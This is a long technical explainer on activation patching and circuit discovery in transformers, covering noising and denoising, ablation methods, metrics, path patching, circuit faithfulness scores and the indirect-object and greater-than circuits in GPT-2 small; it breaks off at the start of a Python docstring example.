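# Activation patching with counterfactual inputs: finding circuits in transformers beyond natural language

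## Transformers, circuits and the idea of swapping activations

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define in *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms people can understand. Researchers developed it mostly on English sentences, but it also applies to networks whose inputs are sums, programs, trees, chess positions or proteins. Formal rules determine the right answer for these inputs, which is an advantage because a researcher can often calculate what the output should become after a swap.

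### From tokens to logits

Almost all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The subtraction "226 – 68 =" illustrates how they work. It is the running example for Llama3-8B, a language model from Meta, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024). The model first splits its input into tokens, the units it processes. Every whole number from 0 to 1,000 is a single token in Llama3-8B, so this input has four tokens: 226, the minus sign, 68 and the equals sign. Each token has a position, counted from the left. The model's task is to predict the next token, which should be 158.

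Every token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a vector of numbers that the model acquired in training. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each position. The layers of the network then revise this vector. A layer consists of a set of attention heads followed by an MLP (a multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward block), and both add their results to the stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this out as two additions, which in simplified notation are:

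x_mid = x + (sum of the outputs of the layer's attention heads)

x_new = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it out.

Attention heads move information between positions. At the start, the vector at the equals sign contains nothing about 226 or 68; it is the same embedding that an equals sign has in any other sum. A head at that position gives a weight to each position up to and including its own, multiplies the vectors there by learned matrices, and adds the weighted total to the stream at the equals sign. The query and key matrices set the weights, which determine where the information comes from. The value and output matrices determine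 what the head copies and in what form it arrives. In a model like Llama3-8B, no position can receive information from later ones, so only the last position has access to the whole sum.

The MLP, by contrast, works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the MLP's neurons.

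After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. Since every component merely adds its output to the stream, the logit of "158" is itself a sum, with one term from the original embedding, one from each head and one from each MLP. (A rescaling step called layer normalisation makes the sum less tidy in practice.)

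Nikankin and colleagues patched activations from other sums, such as "21 + 17 =", into Llama3-8B and worked out roughly which components do what. The first MLP matters at the positions of the numbers and the operator. A few attention heads each carry information from one of those positions to the equals sign. MLPs in the middle and later layers then raise the answer's logit at the equals sign.

### The network as a graph

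This additive design makes it natural to draw a transformer as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from one component to a later one that reads its output from the residual stream. Edges can skip layers. For example, an MLP in layer 9 can read the output of a head in layer 2 directly, because that output is still part of the running sum. Elhage and colleagues describe the connection between any two layers with "virtual weights", the product of the matrix the earlier layer uses to write to the residual stream and the matrix the later layer uses to read from it.

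Such graphs grow quickly. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model often used as a test case, has 12 layers of 12 heads. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) count about 32,000 edges in its graph. For example, a single head in the last layer can read from the embedding, 132 earlier heads and 11 earlier MLPs. It reads each of these 144 sources separately for its query, key and value, which gives 432 edges.

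Researchers choose how detailed the graph is. A coarse graph might have one node per head and MLP, while a finer one could have one per neuron, or a separate copy of every component at every token position. The graph also separates direct and indirect effects. A head may affect the output directly, through the term it adds to the logits, and indirectly, by changing what a later component computes.

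*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph of this graph that is responsible for some behaviour. The circuit it describes, for a task about names in English sentences, contains 26 attention heads. In the transformer literature, the nodes of a circuit are usually whole components. Earlier work on image models used finer nodes called features, which are directions in a layer's activations that stand for a recognisable property.

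The phrase "responsible for" makes this definition imprecise. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit operationally as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on the task. More than one subgraph can meet that standard, so it is safer to speak of *a* circuit for a task than of *the* circuit. When they ran the same search repeatedly on a simple copying task, changing only how common the tokens were, they obtained circuits with different edges but found no reliable evidence that these circuits performed different computations.

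### Observing and intervening

One way to study a component is to record its activations and look for patterns, usually with a probe, which is a small classifier that predicts some property from an activation. Nikankin and colleagues trained a linear probe for each layer and position of Llama3-8B to predict the answer from 1,000 possibilities. The probes were highly accurate only at the final position, and only from layer 16 onwards. This helps narrow the search for relevant components, but a probe measures correlation, and the network may not use the information the probe extracts.

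Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built a tiny network in which a probe can recover a value from a unit that has no influence on the output. The network takes three digits x, y and z and outputs their sum. Its three internal units hold x + y, x + y + z and z, respectively. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output is a copy of the second unit, and the first unit has no effect. Yet a probe on the first unit recovers x + y perfectly. Someone who saw only that result could easily conclude that the network adds the first two digits and then adds the third.

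Swapping activations reveals the mistake. Suppose we run the network on (1, 2, 3) and replace the first unit's value, 3, with its value on (4, 5, 6), which is 9. If the network used the partial sum, the output would be 9 + 3 = 12, but it stays at 6. Making the same swap at the second unit changes the output to 15, the total for the other input, as expected if that unit holds the finished sum.

The gap also appears outside toy examples. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, a transformer in which attention runs in both directions, to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. Using probes, they detected the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location they tried. When they swapped activations, they found that only a few of those locations held the relation in a form that affected the output.

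A swap is harder to interpret when the two prompts differ in more than one way. For example, "226 – 68 =" and "21 + 17 =" differ in both numbers and in the operator, so if patching a head between them changes the answer, the head might carry information about any of the three. Replacing "21 + 17 =" with a counterfactual such as "226 – 41 =" would narrow the possibilities, because only the second number changes.

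### Where the method came from

The swap reached the study of language models through causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) starts with a medical example. A drug gives patients headaches, the headaches lead them to take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own effect on the illness. So the drug affects the illness partly directly and partly through the aspirin, which statisticians call the mediator. The paper treats neurons and attention heads as mediators between a model's input and its output.

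They studied gender bias. In one example, after "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" about 0.14 times the probability of "she". With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to about 13.1. They used activation patching to measure how much of this change passed through a given neuron, leaving "nurse" in the input and setting only that neuron to the value it takes when the input contains "man". Such experiments are easier on a network than on a patient, because a network can process the same sentence under any number of interventions, while nobody can observe the same person both with and without the drug.

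In GPT-2 small, on sentences whose meaning depends on what a pronoun refers to, intervening on 10 heads matched the effect of intervening on all 144. This comparison somewhat overstates the importance of those 10, because the researchers chose them for the size of their effect and many of the remaining heads work in the opposite direction.

Also in 2020, Geiger, Richardson and Potts defined the interchange intervention in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. The operation is the same, but they used it to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Their examples were pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "plants" and "flowers". The algorithm works out which word is more general, and reverses the verdict if the sentence contains "not". Its only intermediate variable is the relation between the two words. If some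 activation in BERT plays the role of that variable, swapping it between two examples should change BERT's output exactly when swapping the variable would change the algorithm's output.

Probes detected the word relation at 34 of the 36 locations tested. Geiger and colleagues then chose one location and ran about seven million swaps there, one for every pair drawn from their 2,678 examples. BERT matched the algorithm on several subsets of examples, the largest with 98 members. A subset of even 20 would almost never arise by chance, so the match is real, but it covers a small part of the data. Larger subsets may exist, since the researchers did not search for them exhaustively and tested every pair at only one location.

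The 2021 paper turned this approach into a general method. The researcher writes the proposed algorithm as a causal model, looks for activations that correspond to its variables, and tests the correspondence by swapping activations. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) later developed the theory and extended it to variables spread across several parts of a network.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) made patching widely known under the name causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". They then added random noise to the embeddings of the subject and restored the original vector at one position and layer at a time. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the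 last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Noise can show where information about the subject matters, but it doesn't replace that information with a definite alternative. A second real input provides one, which for arithmetic makes it possible to predict a specific new answer.

### Beyond natural language

Outside natural language, some researchers study small transformers trained from scratch on an algorithmic task. *Circuit Discovery* (Yao and Prakash, 2024) describes one that finds paths through trees. Its input lists the edges of a binary tree along with a root and a goal, and its output is the path between them. The model has six layers with one attention head each and 1.2 million parameters, and it produced exactly the right path for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen examples. A researcher can hope to explain how a network this small behaves on every input of the kind it was built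 for, which Conmy and colleagues (2023) called intractable for language models. Conmy and colleagues also used transformers that were not trained. A compiler called tracr sets the weights so that the network carries out a known program, such as reversing a list, and the researcher can compare a recovered circuit with that program.

Other studies give formal input to ordinary language models. One example is the subtraction in Llama3-8B. Another is a task on Conmy and colleagues' list, in which a small language model predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. In these models, the circuit shares its components with everything else the model learned from text. Nikankin and colleagues did no extra training on arithmetic because they wanted to study the mechanism that ordinary language-model training produces.

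Some transformers use tokens that represent squares on a chessboard, cells in a table or amino acids in a protein instead of text. The residual stream, heads and MLPs work as they do in a language model, but attention often runs in both directions, and the output may be a move, a class label or a number instead of the next token. A researcher patching such a model has to reconsider what counts as a small change to the input and how to measure a change in the output.

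## How one patching experiment works

### Three runs and a score

Take the subtraction "226 – 68 =" again, and suppose a researcher suspects that one attention head in Llama3-8B carries the second number to the equals sign. The clean input is that sum, with the answer 158, and the counterfactual input is "226 – 41 =", with the answer 185. Both have four tokens, so each position in one run has a counterpart in the other. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, lay out the procedure as three runs:

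1. In the clean run, the model processes "226 – 68 =" and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the counterfactual run, the model processes "226 – 41 =" and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes "226 – 41 =" again, but the researcher overwrites the head's output with the stored one from the clean run. Everything downstream of the head then recomputes from the altered value.

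If the head does carry the second number, the third run should move away from 185 and towards 158. The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of 158 minus the logit of 185. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that it is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the counterfactual run and 1 in the patched run. The normalised effect is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

effect = (patched − counterfactual) / (clean − counterfactual) = (1 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 3/5 = 0.6

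A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean logit difference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that scores can also fall outside this range. For example, a patched value of 4 would score 1.2, and one of −3 would score −0.2.

Even a fairly high score can be misleading. A patch that broke the computation and left the two logits equal would bring the logit difference to 0, which gives a score of 0.4. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore advise checking the two answers separately. If the head supplies the number 68, the patch should raise the logit of 158, and lowering the logit of 185 isn't enough.

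One pair of inputs is weak evidence, so researchers average the effect over many pairs, often several hundred. They then repeat the experiment for every head, or for every layer and position. This is slow in a large network, so researchers often use a gradient-based estimate instead. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe this estimate in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* as covering all edges in one forward and one backward pass.

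The result also depends on the counterfactual, because patching only finds components that behave differently on the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from an Italian version of the prompt shows where the model stores the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where it handles the landmark. In the subtraction, a head that detects the minus sign would score about 0 however important it is, since both inputs contain a minus sign. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the counterfactual input largely defines the task.

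### Noising and denoising

The experiment above is an example of denoising, which puts a clean activation into a counterfactual run and checks whether the model recovers the right answer. Noising does the reverse. While the model processes "226 – 68 =", the researcher inserts the head's activation from "226 – 41 =" and measures how much the model's preference for the right answer drops. If the logit difference fell from 3 to 2, the patch would have removed 1/5, or 0.2, of the gap.

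The same head might restore 0.6 of the gap under denoising but remove only 0.2 under noising. Both measurements can be correct, because denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda show how the two results can differ using a component C that depends on two earlier components, A and B. Both A and B are right in the clean run and wrong in the counterfactual run.

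| How C works | Denoise A alone | Noise A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect, because B is still wrong | C fails |
| C needs only one of A and B | C recovers | No effect, because B is still right |

In the first case only noising finds A and B, and in the second case only denoising does. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third case, in which C sums its inputs and both directions find both components. The paper uses these differences to classify the edges of a circuit. An edge that only noising finds belongs to an AND, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR, and one that both find belongs to a sum. Most methods for finding circuits use only noising, so they tend to miss part of any OR.

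The OR case is common enough to matter. When Wang and colleagues ablated the three heads in GPT-2 small that copy the correct name to the output, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a general version for an idealised model. In that model, if several components each carry enough information to flip a decision, patching in any one of them flips it, but removing any one may not change it.

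A component can also be sufficient to restore the output without being the whole circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". With random words as the counterfactual, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both embeddings, while denoising identifies only the neuron, because its restored value was computed from the clean head and embeddings. In the extreme case, restoring the whole residual stream at the last position after the last layer always scores 1, but this doesn't show how the network reached its answer.

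Adding the scores of single components therefore doesn't reliably give the effect of patching them together. In the OR case, noising A or B alone has no effect, but noising both destroys the behaviour. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) proves that the effect of patching a set of components generally includes interaction terms that no single-component measurement can detect. Zhang and Nanda had earlier found that restoring several neighbouring MLP layers of GPT-2 XL together typically gave a peak effect at least 20% larger than the sum of the separate effects.

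### What to write in place of an activation

Both directions need a replacement value, and it doesn't have to come from a second input. The simplest choice is zero, but this can give later components inputs they never normally receive. Suppose a component's output is always between 9 and 11, depending on the input, and a later component responds to the deviation from 10. Setting the output to zero, known as zero ablation, produces a deviation of −10, ten times larger than any the later component normally receives. If the model's answer then changes, the cause might be this abnormal input rather than the loss of information. Wang and colleagues suspected a similar problem when zero ablation gave them noisy results. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also found that, under zero ablation, a reduced model had to keep more components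 to perform well.

Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a dataset, 10 in this example. This removes whatever varies across the dataset and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of dataset matters. Wang and colleagues studied sentences in which one of two names appears twice. They took their averages from sentences with three different names, because an average over the original sentences would have preserved the fact that a name was repeated. Similarly, an average over subtractions alone would preserve the fact that the operation is subtraction.

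An average can still be unnatural. For example, a component that outputs only 9 or 11 can average 10, a value it never outputs. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) puts zero and mean replacement on a common scale and finds that some of the resulting values lie outside the network's normal range. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead uses the constant that reduces the model's performance least.

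Adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings, as Meng and colleagues do in causal tracing, creates a counterfactual run without a counterfactual input, which is convenient when no good substitute token exists. However, the result is sensitive to the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than in the original experiments, the model can produce the right answer without any patching.

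The fourth choice is the component's activation on another input, which is called resample ablation when the aim is to remove information. Mueller and colleagues favour it because the component does take that value on some input. But the combination of values may still be new to the network. If two heads both carry the second number to the equals sign and the researcher patches only one, the later layers receive 68 from one head and 41 from the other, which no real subtraction would produce.

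*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that such departures from a network's natural activations are common across many kinds of intervention. Some are harmless and others are "pernicious", depending on how the rest of the network responds to the unfamiliar state. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests whether researchers can detect the harmful ones. It gives a model extra pathways that have no effect on the benchmark prompts, which creates cases where the misleading interventions are known in advance.

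### How to measure the change

The logit difference has two advantages. Like the logits themselves, it is roughly a sum of the components' direct contributions. The subtraction also cancels anything that changes both answers' logits equally. For example, a head that raises the logits of all numbers equally after an equals sign doesn't change the difference between the logits for 158 and 185.

Probability is easier to understand but distorts the size of effects. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Near 100%, even a large increase in the logit barely changes the probability.

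KL divergence compares the model's entire output distribution with the one from the clean run. It sums P(t) × log(P(t)/Q(t)) over all tokens t, where P is the clean distribution and Q is the distribution being tested. The result is zero only if the two are identical. KL divergence is useful when there is no obvious wrong answer to compare with the correct one, but it also counts changes in the probabilities of tokens unrelated to the task.

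Accuracy measures only whether the right answer ranks first. In the invented example, patching a head that raises the logit difference from −2 to −0.5 closes 0.3 of the gap but leaves accuracy unchanged, because 185 still ranks first. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer continuous metrics for exploration and consider accuracy acceptable for confirming a finished circuit. All four metrics assume that the answer is one token, so they need adjusting for outputs such as quantities, chess moves or long sequences.

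Current practice owes much to a 2023 comparison by Zhang and Nanda, who varied both the counterfactual and the metric at a time when each paper tended to use its own method. In one test, they patched groups of MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual recall prompts. Gaussian noise produced the clear peak in the early-to-middle layers that Meng and colleagues had reported, but real prompts about a different subject produced a peak between a fifth and a half as high.

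The second test used the name task in GPT-2 small, where a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" should end in "Mary". One version swapped the second "John" for "Mary", and the other added noise to it. The two methods flagged different sets of heads. Noise also disturbed the heads that copy the name. On clean sentences, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After a swap they switched to the other name, but under noise they put 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the earlier heads that steer this attention recovered the full logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it under noise. This is fairly good evidence that noise damages the mechanism as well as removing information.

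The choice of metric mattered most for heads that make the right answer less likely. GPT-2 small has two prominent ones for this task, and probability missed one of them after a swap because a harmful head could lower the right name's probability by at most 0.03, its average in the counterfactual run. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, that average fell to 0.0005 and probability missed both heads, while the logit difference still detected them.

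They recommended real counterfactual inputs and the logit difference, and Mueller and colleagues later adopted both for their benchmark. The 2023 experiments covered only denoising, and only in language models with up to 6 billion parameters. The experiments also showed that the choice of tokens to change can matter as much as the metric. Experiments that changed the second "John" missed most of the three name-copying heads, while those that changed the first two names found all three with almost every technique.

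### Path patching

Patching a component changes the input of everything downstream that reads from it. Path patching restricts the change to one route. Suppose head A feeds head B, both feed a late component C, and C's output is the logit difference. Let B = 2A and C = A + B. On the clean input, A is 1, so B is 2 and C is 3. On the counterfactual input, all three are 0.

Ordinary noising of A lowers C from 3 to 0. To isolate the direct route, the researcher changes only what C receives from A and keeps B at its clean value. C is then 0 + 2 = 2, a loss of 1. To isolate the route through B, the researcher changes only what B receives from A. C is then 1 + 0 = 1, a loss of 2, so two-thirds of A's effect passes through B. If C had read only from B, ordinary patching of A could have given the same result, but patching the direct route would have had no effect.

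Wang and colleagues, who introduced the technique, use four runs. The first two record activations on the clean and counterfactual inputs. The third uses the clean input, with the sending head set to its counterfactual value and all other heads frozen at their clean values, and saves the receiving component's output. The fourth uses the clean input with only the receiver set to that saved value. The third run recomputes the MLPs, so a path that counts as "direct" may pass through MLPs but not through other heads.

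Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the idea to any set of paths by giving each path its own copy of the input. A network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, and a residual stream computes f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x. The input x appears four times, once for each path from input to output:

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

To test whether the second layer uses the output of the first, the experimenter sets x₃ to the counterfactual input and the other three copies to the clean input. If the model's output stays the same, that path is unimportant. The method can also score a whole hypothesis. For a small two-layer model that continues repeated text, an initial account of two attention heads explained 28.2% of their effect on the model's predictions, and a version with more paths explained 48.6%.

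Holding one component fixed while changing another can also expose interactions that ordinary patching misses. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows how to construct such a case. Suppose that C in the example is actually A + B + (A − 1)(B − 2A). When the researcher patches A, B recomputes to 2A, so the extra term is zero. When the researcher patches B, A stays at its clean value of 1, so the term is again zero. No replacement value for A alone or B alone can therefore distinguish this rule from A + B. But with A set to 0 and B held at 2, A + B gives 2 and the longer rule gives 0.

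In 185 recorded runs from GPT-2 small and two larger models, Kadu and colleagues found no interaction, within the class they tested, that single patches hid completely. But in 171 of the runs, the interaction they were looking for was over ten times more visible when they patched both components together. They also checked a well-known connection in the circuit for the name task, where changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of 2.62%. That is reassuring for this connection, but they call the result exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

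### Scoring a whole circuit

Once a researcher has a candidate circuit, the natural test is to ablate everything outside it and see whether the network can still do the task. Write F(C) for the average logit difference when only the circuit C keeps its own activations, F(M) for that of the full model, and F(∅) for that of a model with every component ablated. Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as

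faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

Faithfulness is the normalised effect applied to many components at once. If the ablation uses counterfactual activations, a fully ablated model reproduces the counterfactual run. With the earlier numbers, a circuit that reaches a logit difference of 2.5 on its own has a faithfulness of (2.5 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.9. In 2022, Wang and colleagues used a simpler measure, the difference between F(M) and F(C). This difference was 0.46 for their circuit, which kept 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56.

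A circuit's score depends on which components the test can ablate. For example, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) scores a circuit by ablating only MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards, and leaves every attention head intact. Some of the measured performance may therefore come from components that were never candidates for ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that the replacement value also affects the score.

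Faithfulness can also exceed 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 0.20 for one kind of ambiguous sentence and 3.48 for another. A score above 1 can occur when a circuit leaves out components that lower the right answer's logit, and so outperforms the full model. Someone looking for the components that help with a task may welcome a high score, but a circuit meant to explain the whole model should score close to 1.

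A faithful circuit may still be only part of the mechanism. Suppose a network has two identical branches and either one is enough. A circuit containing just the first branch has a faithfulness of 1, although the model uses both. Completeness is meant to catch this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measure it by ablating the circuit and keeping the rest of the model, M∖C:

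completeness = (F(M∖C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

Here the ideal score is 0, meaning that nothing outside the circuit can do the task. The one-branch circuit scores 1, the worst result, because the second branch still works. Neither measure is enough on its own. If a task requires two components together, a circuit with only one of them has a perfect completeness score, since removing it breaks the network, but its faithfulness is 0.

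Wang and colleagues set a stricter standard for completeness. For every subset K of the circuit C, removing K from C and removing K from the full model M should leave similar performance F, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small. The number of subsets doubles with each added component, so in practice researchers can only test a sample.

Minimality asks whether every component in the circuit deserves its place. Removing one component and looking for a drop isn't enough, because in the two-branch network the other branch would cover for it. Wang and colleagues therefore allow the researcher to remove some other set K first. A component v passes if, for some K, removing it as well makes a large difference:

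|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

For a component in the first branch, K would be the second branch. Every head in the circuit passed, though some changed the logit difference by little more than 1% of its original value. Mueller and colleagues take a less strict approach. They measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges to all of them, which rewards methods that recover the behaviour with few edges.

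## Circuits found by patching in language tasks

### Choosing between two names

The best-known circuit found by patching is GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should predict "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in random single-token names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time.

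A simple rule solves the task: list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other. To test whether the network does something similar, the researchers used counterfactuals with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the office, Sarah gave a book to", which have no single plausible answer.

Wang and colleagues then ran path patching backwards from the output, starting with each head's direct contribution to the logits at the last position. Patching any of three heads in layers 9 and 10 sharply lowered the logit difference. These heads give the right name's position a large attention weight (0.59 on average) and copy what they attend to. When the researchers passed a name's vector through one of these heads' value and output matrices, that name was among the top five output tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. They called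 these heads name movers. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the logit of the names they attend to.

The second round patched the paths into the name movers' queries to find out why these heads attend more to "Mary" than to "John". It identified four heads in layers 7 and 8 that attend from the last position to the second "John". With all four patched, the name movers attended more to the first "John". These four are called S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject). A third round, on the paths into the values of the S-inhibition heads, identified heads that attend from the second "John", some to the first "John" and others to the word after it, "and".

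The heads that attend to the word after the first "John" are induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues had already described. An induction head normally continues repeated text. Suppose "Harry Potter" appeared earlier and the text has just reached "Harry" again. A previous-token head in an earlier layer has added information about "Harry" to the vector at "Potter". The induction head's query at the second "Harry" matches that information, so the head attends to "Potter" and raises the logit for "Potter". Wang and colleagues checked this on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of English doesn't help. But in the name task, the output of these heads serves as a pointer to the first "John", and the researchers did not work out how.

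| Class | Heads | Works at | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Word after first "John" | First "John" | Lets induction heads find this position |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Second "John" | First "John" | Marks the name as repeated |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | Word after first "John" | Marks the name as repeated |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Last position | Second "John" | Steers name movers away from "John" |
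| Name mover | 3 | Last position | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Last position | Names | Lowers the logit of the name |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Last position | Varies | Replaces missing name movers |

Further counterfactuals showed what information the S-inhibition heads pass on. Swapping the first two names gives "When Mary and John went to the office, John gave a book to", which moves the first "John" but keeps "Mary" as the answer. Patching the S-inhibition heads from this sentence into the original lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". Patching from a sentence with different names in the original order lowered it only to 2.45. The heads therefore carry both the position and the identity of the repeated name, and position matters more. Across six combinations of position and name, the logit difference was roughly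 2.31p + 0.99t, where p is 1 for the original position and −1 for the swapped one, and t is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the other name in the sentence.

The circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit difference and passes the minimality test, but it does worse on completeness. Removing random subsets of heads, or whole classes of heads, affected the circuit and the full model similarly. But a search for the worst case found subsets whose removal left their logit differences up to 3.09 apart, compared with the model's original logit difference of 3.56. These subsets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation, so the account is incomplete. It also explains little about the MLPs, which the researchers left intact in these tests. The model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, so the 87% is the performance of 26 heads plus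 every MLP in the network. Researchers now use this circuit to test automated search methods, and also study its failures on unusual inputs.

### Backup heads

Removing all three name movers barely hurt performance, so Wang and colleagues repeated the first round of path patching on the damaged network to see which heads had taken over. They kept the eight strongest as backup name movers. Four of these behave much like ordinary name movers, and the rest have more varied attention patterns. The negative name movers also helped to compensate, as their harmful effect shrank and one began to favour the right name.

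*Copy Suppression* (2023) found that negative name movers and backup heads compensate in different ways when the name movers are removed. A negative name mover suppresses a word that earlier layers already predict, so without the name movers it has less to suppress. Backup heads normally attend less to a name because the name movers have already promoted it. When the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it.

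This is the OR case, in which ablating one component and letting the rest of the network recompute understates its importance. Path patching avoids this by holding the other heads fixed, which is why the name movers stood out in the first round. But path patching gives the backup heads low scores, because they contribute little while the name movers are working. The researchers found them only after removing the name movers and patching again. A score near zero is therefore poor evidence that a component has no part in the task.

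The effect also appears outside this task. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when a model recalls facts, ablating one attention layer makes another contribute more. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) ablated single heads in models of several sizes and families and found compensation, usually incomplete, for many heads in the later layers.

### Greater-than

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studies a task where the network has to compute the answer rather than select it from the prompt, as in the name task. The prompt is a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and any two-digit token above 32 is a valid continuation. Because a logit difference between two tokens can't cover so many right answers, the metric is the total probability of valid end years minus the total probability of invalid ones. GPT-2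 small averaged 81.7% on this metric.

The counterfactual input changes the last two digits of the start year to 01. A component that receives this input promotes any year after 01, including wrong answers such as 15. Patching direct paths to the logits showed that the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 mattered most, along with one head in layer 9. Further rounds of patching found seven heads in layers 5 to 9 that bring the start year to the end of the sentence, where these MLPs can use it.

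To see what each component contributes, Hanna and colleagues multiplied its output by the matrix that produces the logits. The heads' outputs favour the start year, 32 in the example. The outputs of MLPs 9 and 10 favour the years above it, and those of MLP 11 favour roughly the next 50 years. MLP 8 works mainly through the later MLPs. Patching its direct path to the logits reduced performance by 14%, while patching its paths through the other MLPs reduced it by 39%. So the heads carry the start year to the MLPs, which make the comparison. In MLP 10, the summed outputs of the ten most important of its 3,072 neurons produce a rough version of the comparison, though no single neuron does.

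The researchers gave the real input only to the paths in the circuit and the 01 input to everything else. The score was 72.7%, about 89% of the original. Reversing the inputs gave −36.6%, meaning that the model assigned more probability to invalid years than to valid ones. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) re-examined the connections. The one from MLP 8 to MLP 9 held up best, while most of the others ranked behind the embeddings and components in the first layer.

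The same circuit also handles related prompts. It recovered 98.8% of performance on sentences about when something started and ended, and 88.9% on price ranges. On a list of increasing years it recovered only 67.8%, which rose to 90.3% when one more MLP and two more heads were added. GPT-2 small also uses the circuit where it shouldn't. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", which requires an earlier year, it predicts a later one. The circuit is therefore more flexible than memorisation of particular sentences, but the model doesn't reliably identify which comparison a sentence requires.

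### Argument names in Python

A circuit found in 2023 in a small model trained on English and Python moves closer to formal text. The model has four layers of attention heads and no MLPs. Its task is to continue a docstring, the documentation inside a Python function:

```
def plan(self, tower, apple, river, stone, cloud):
    """
    :param apple: first item
    :param river: second item
    :param
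```

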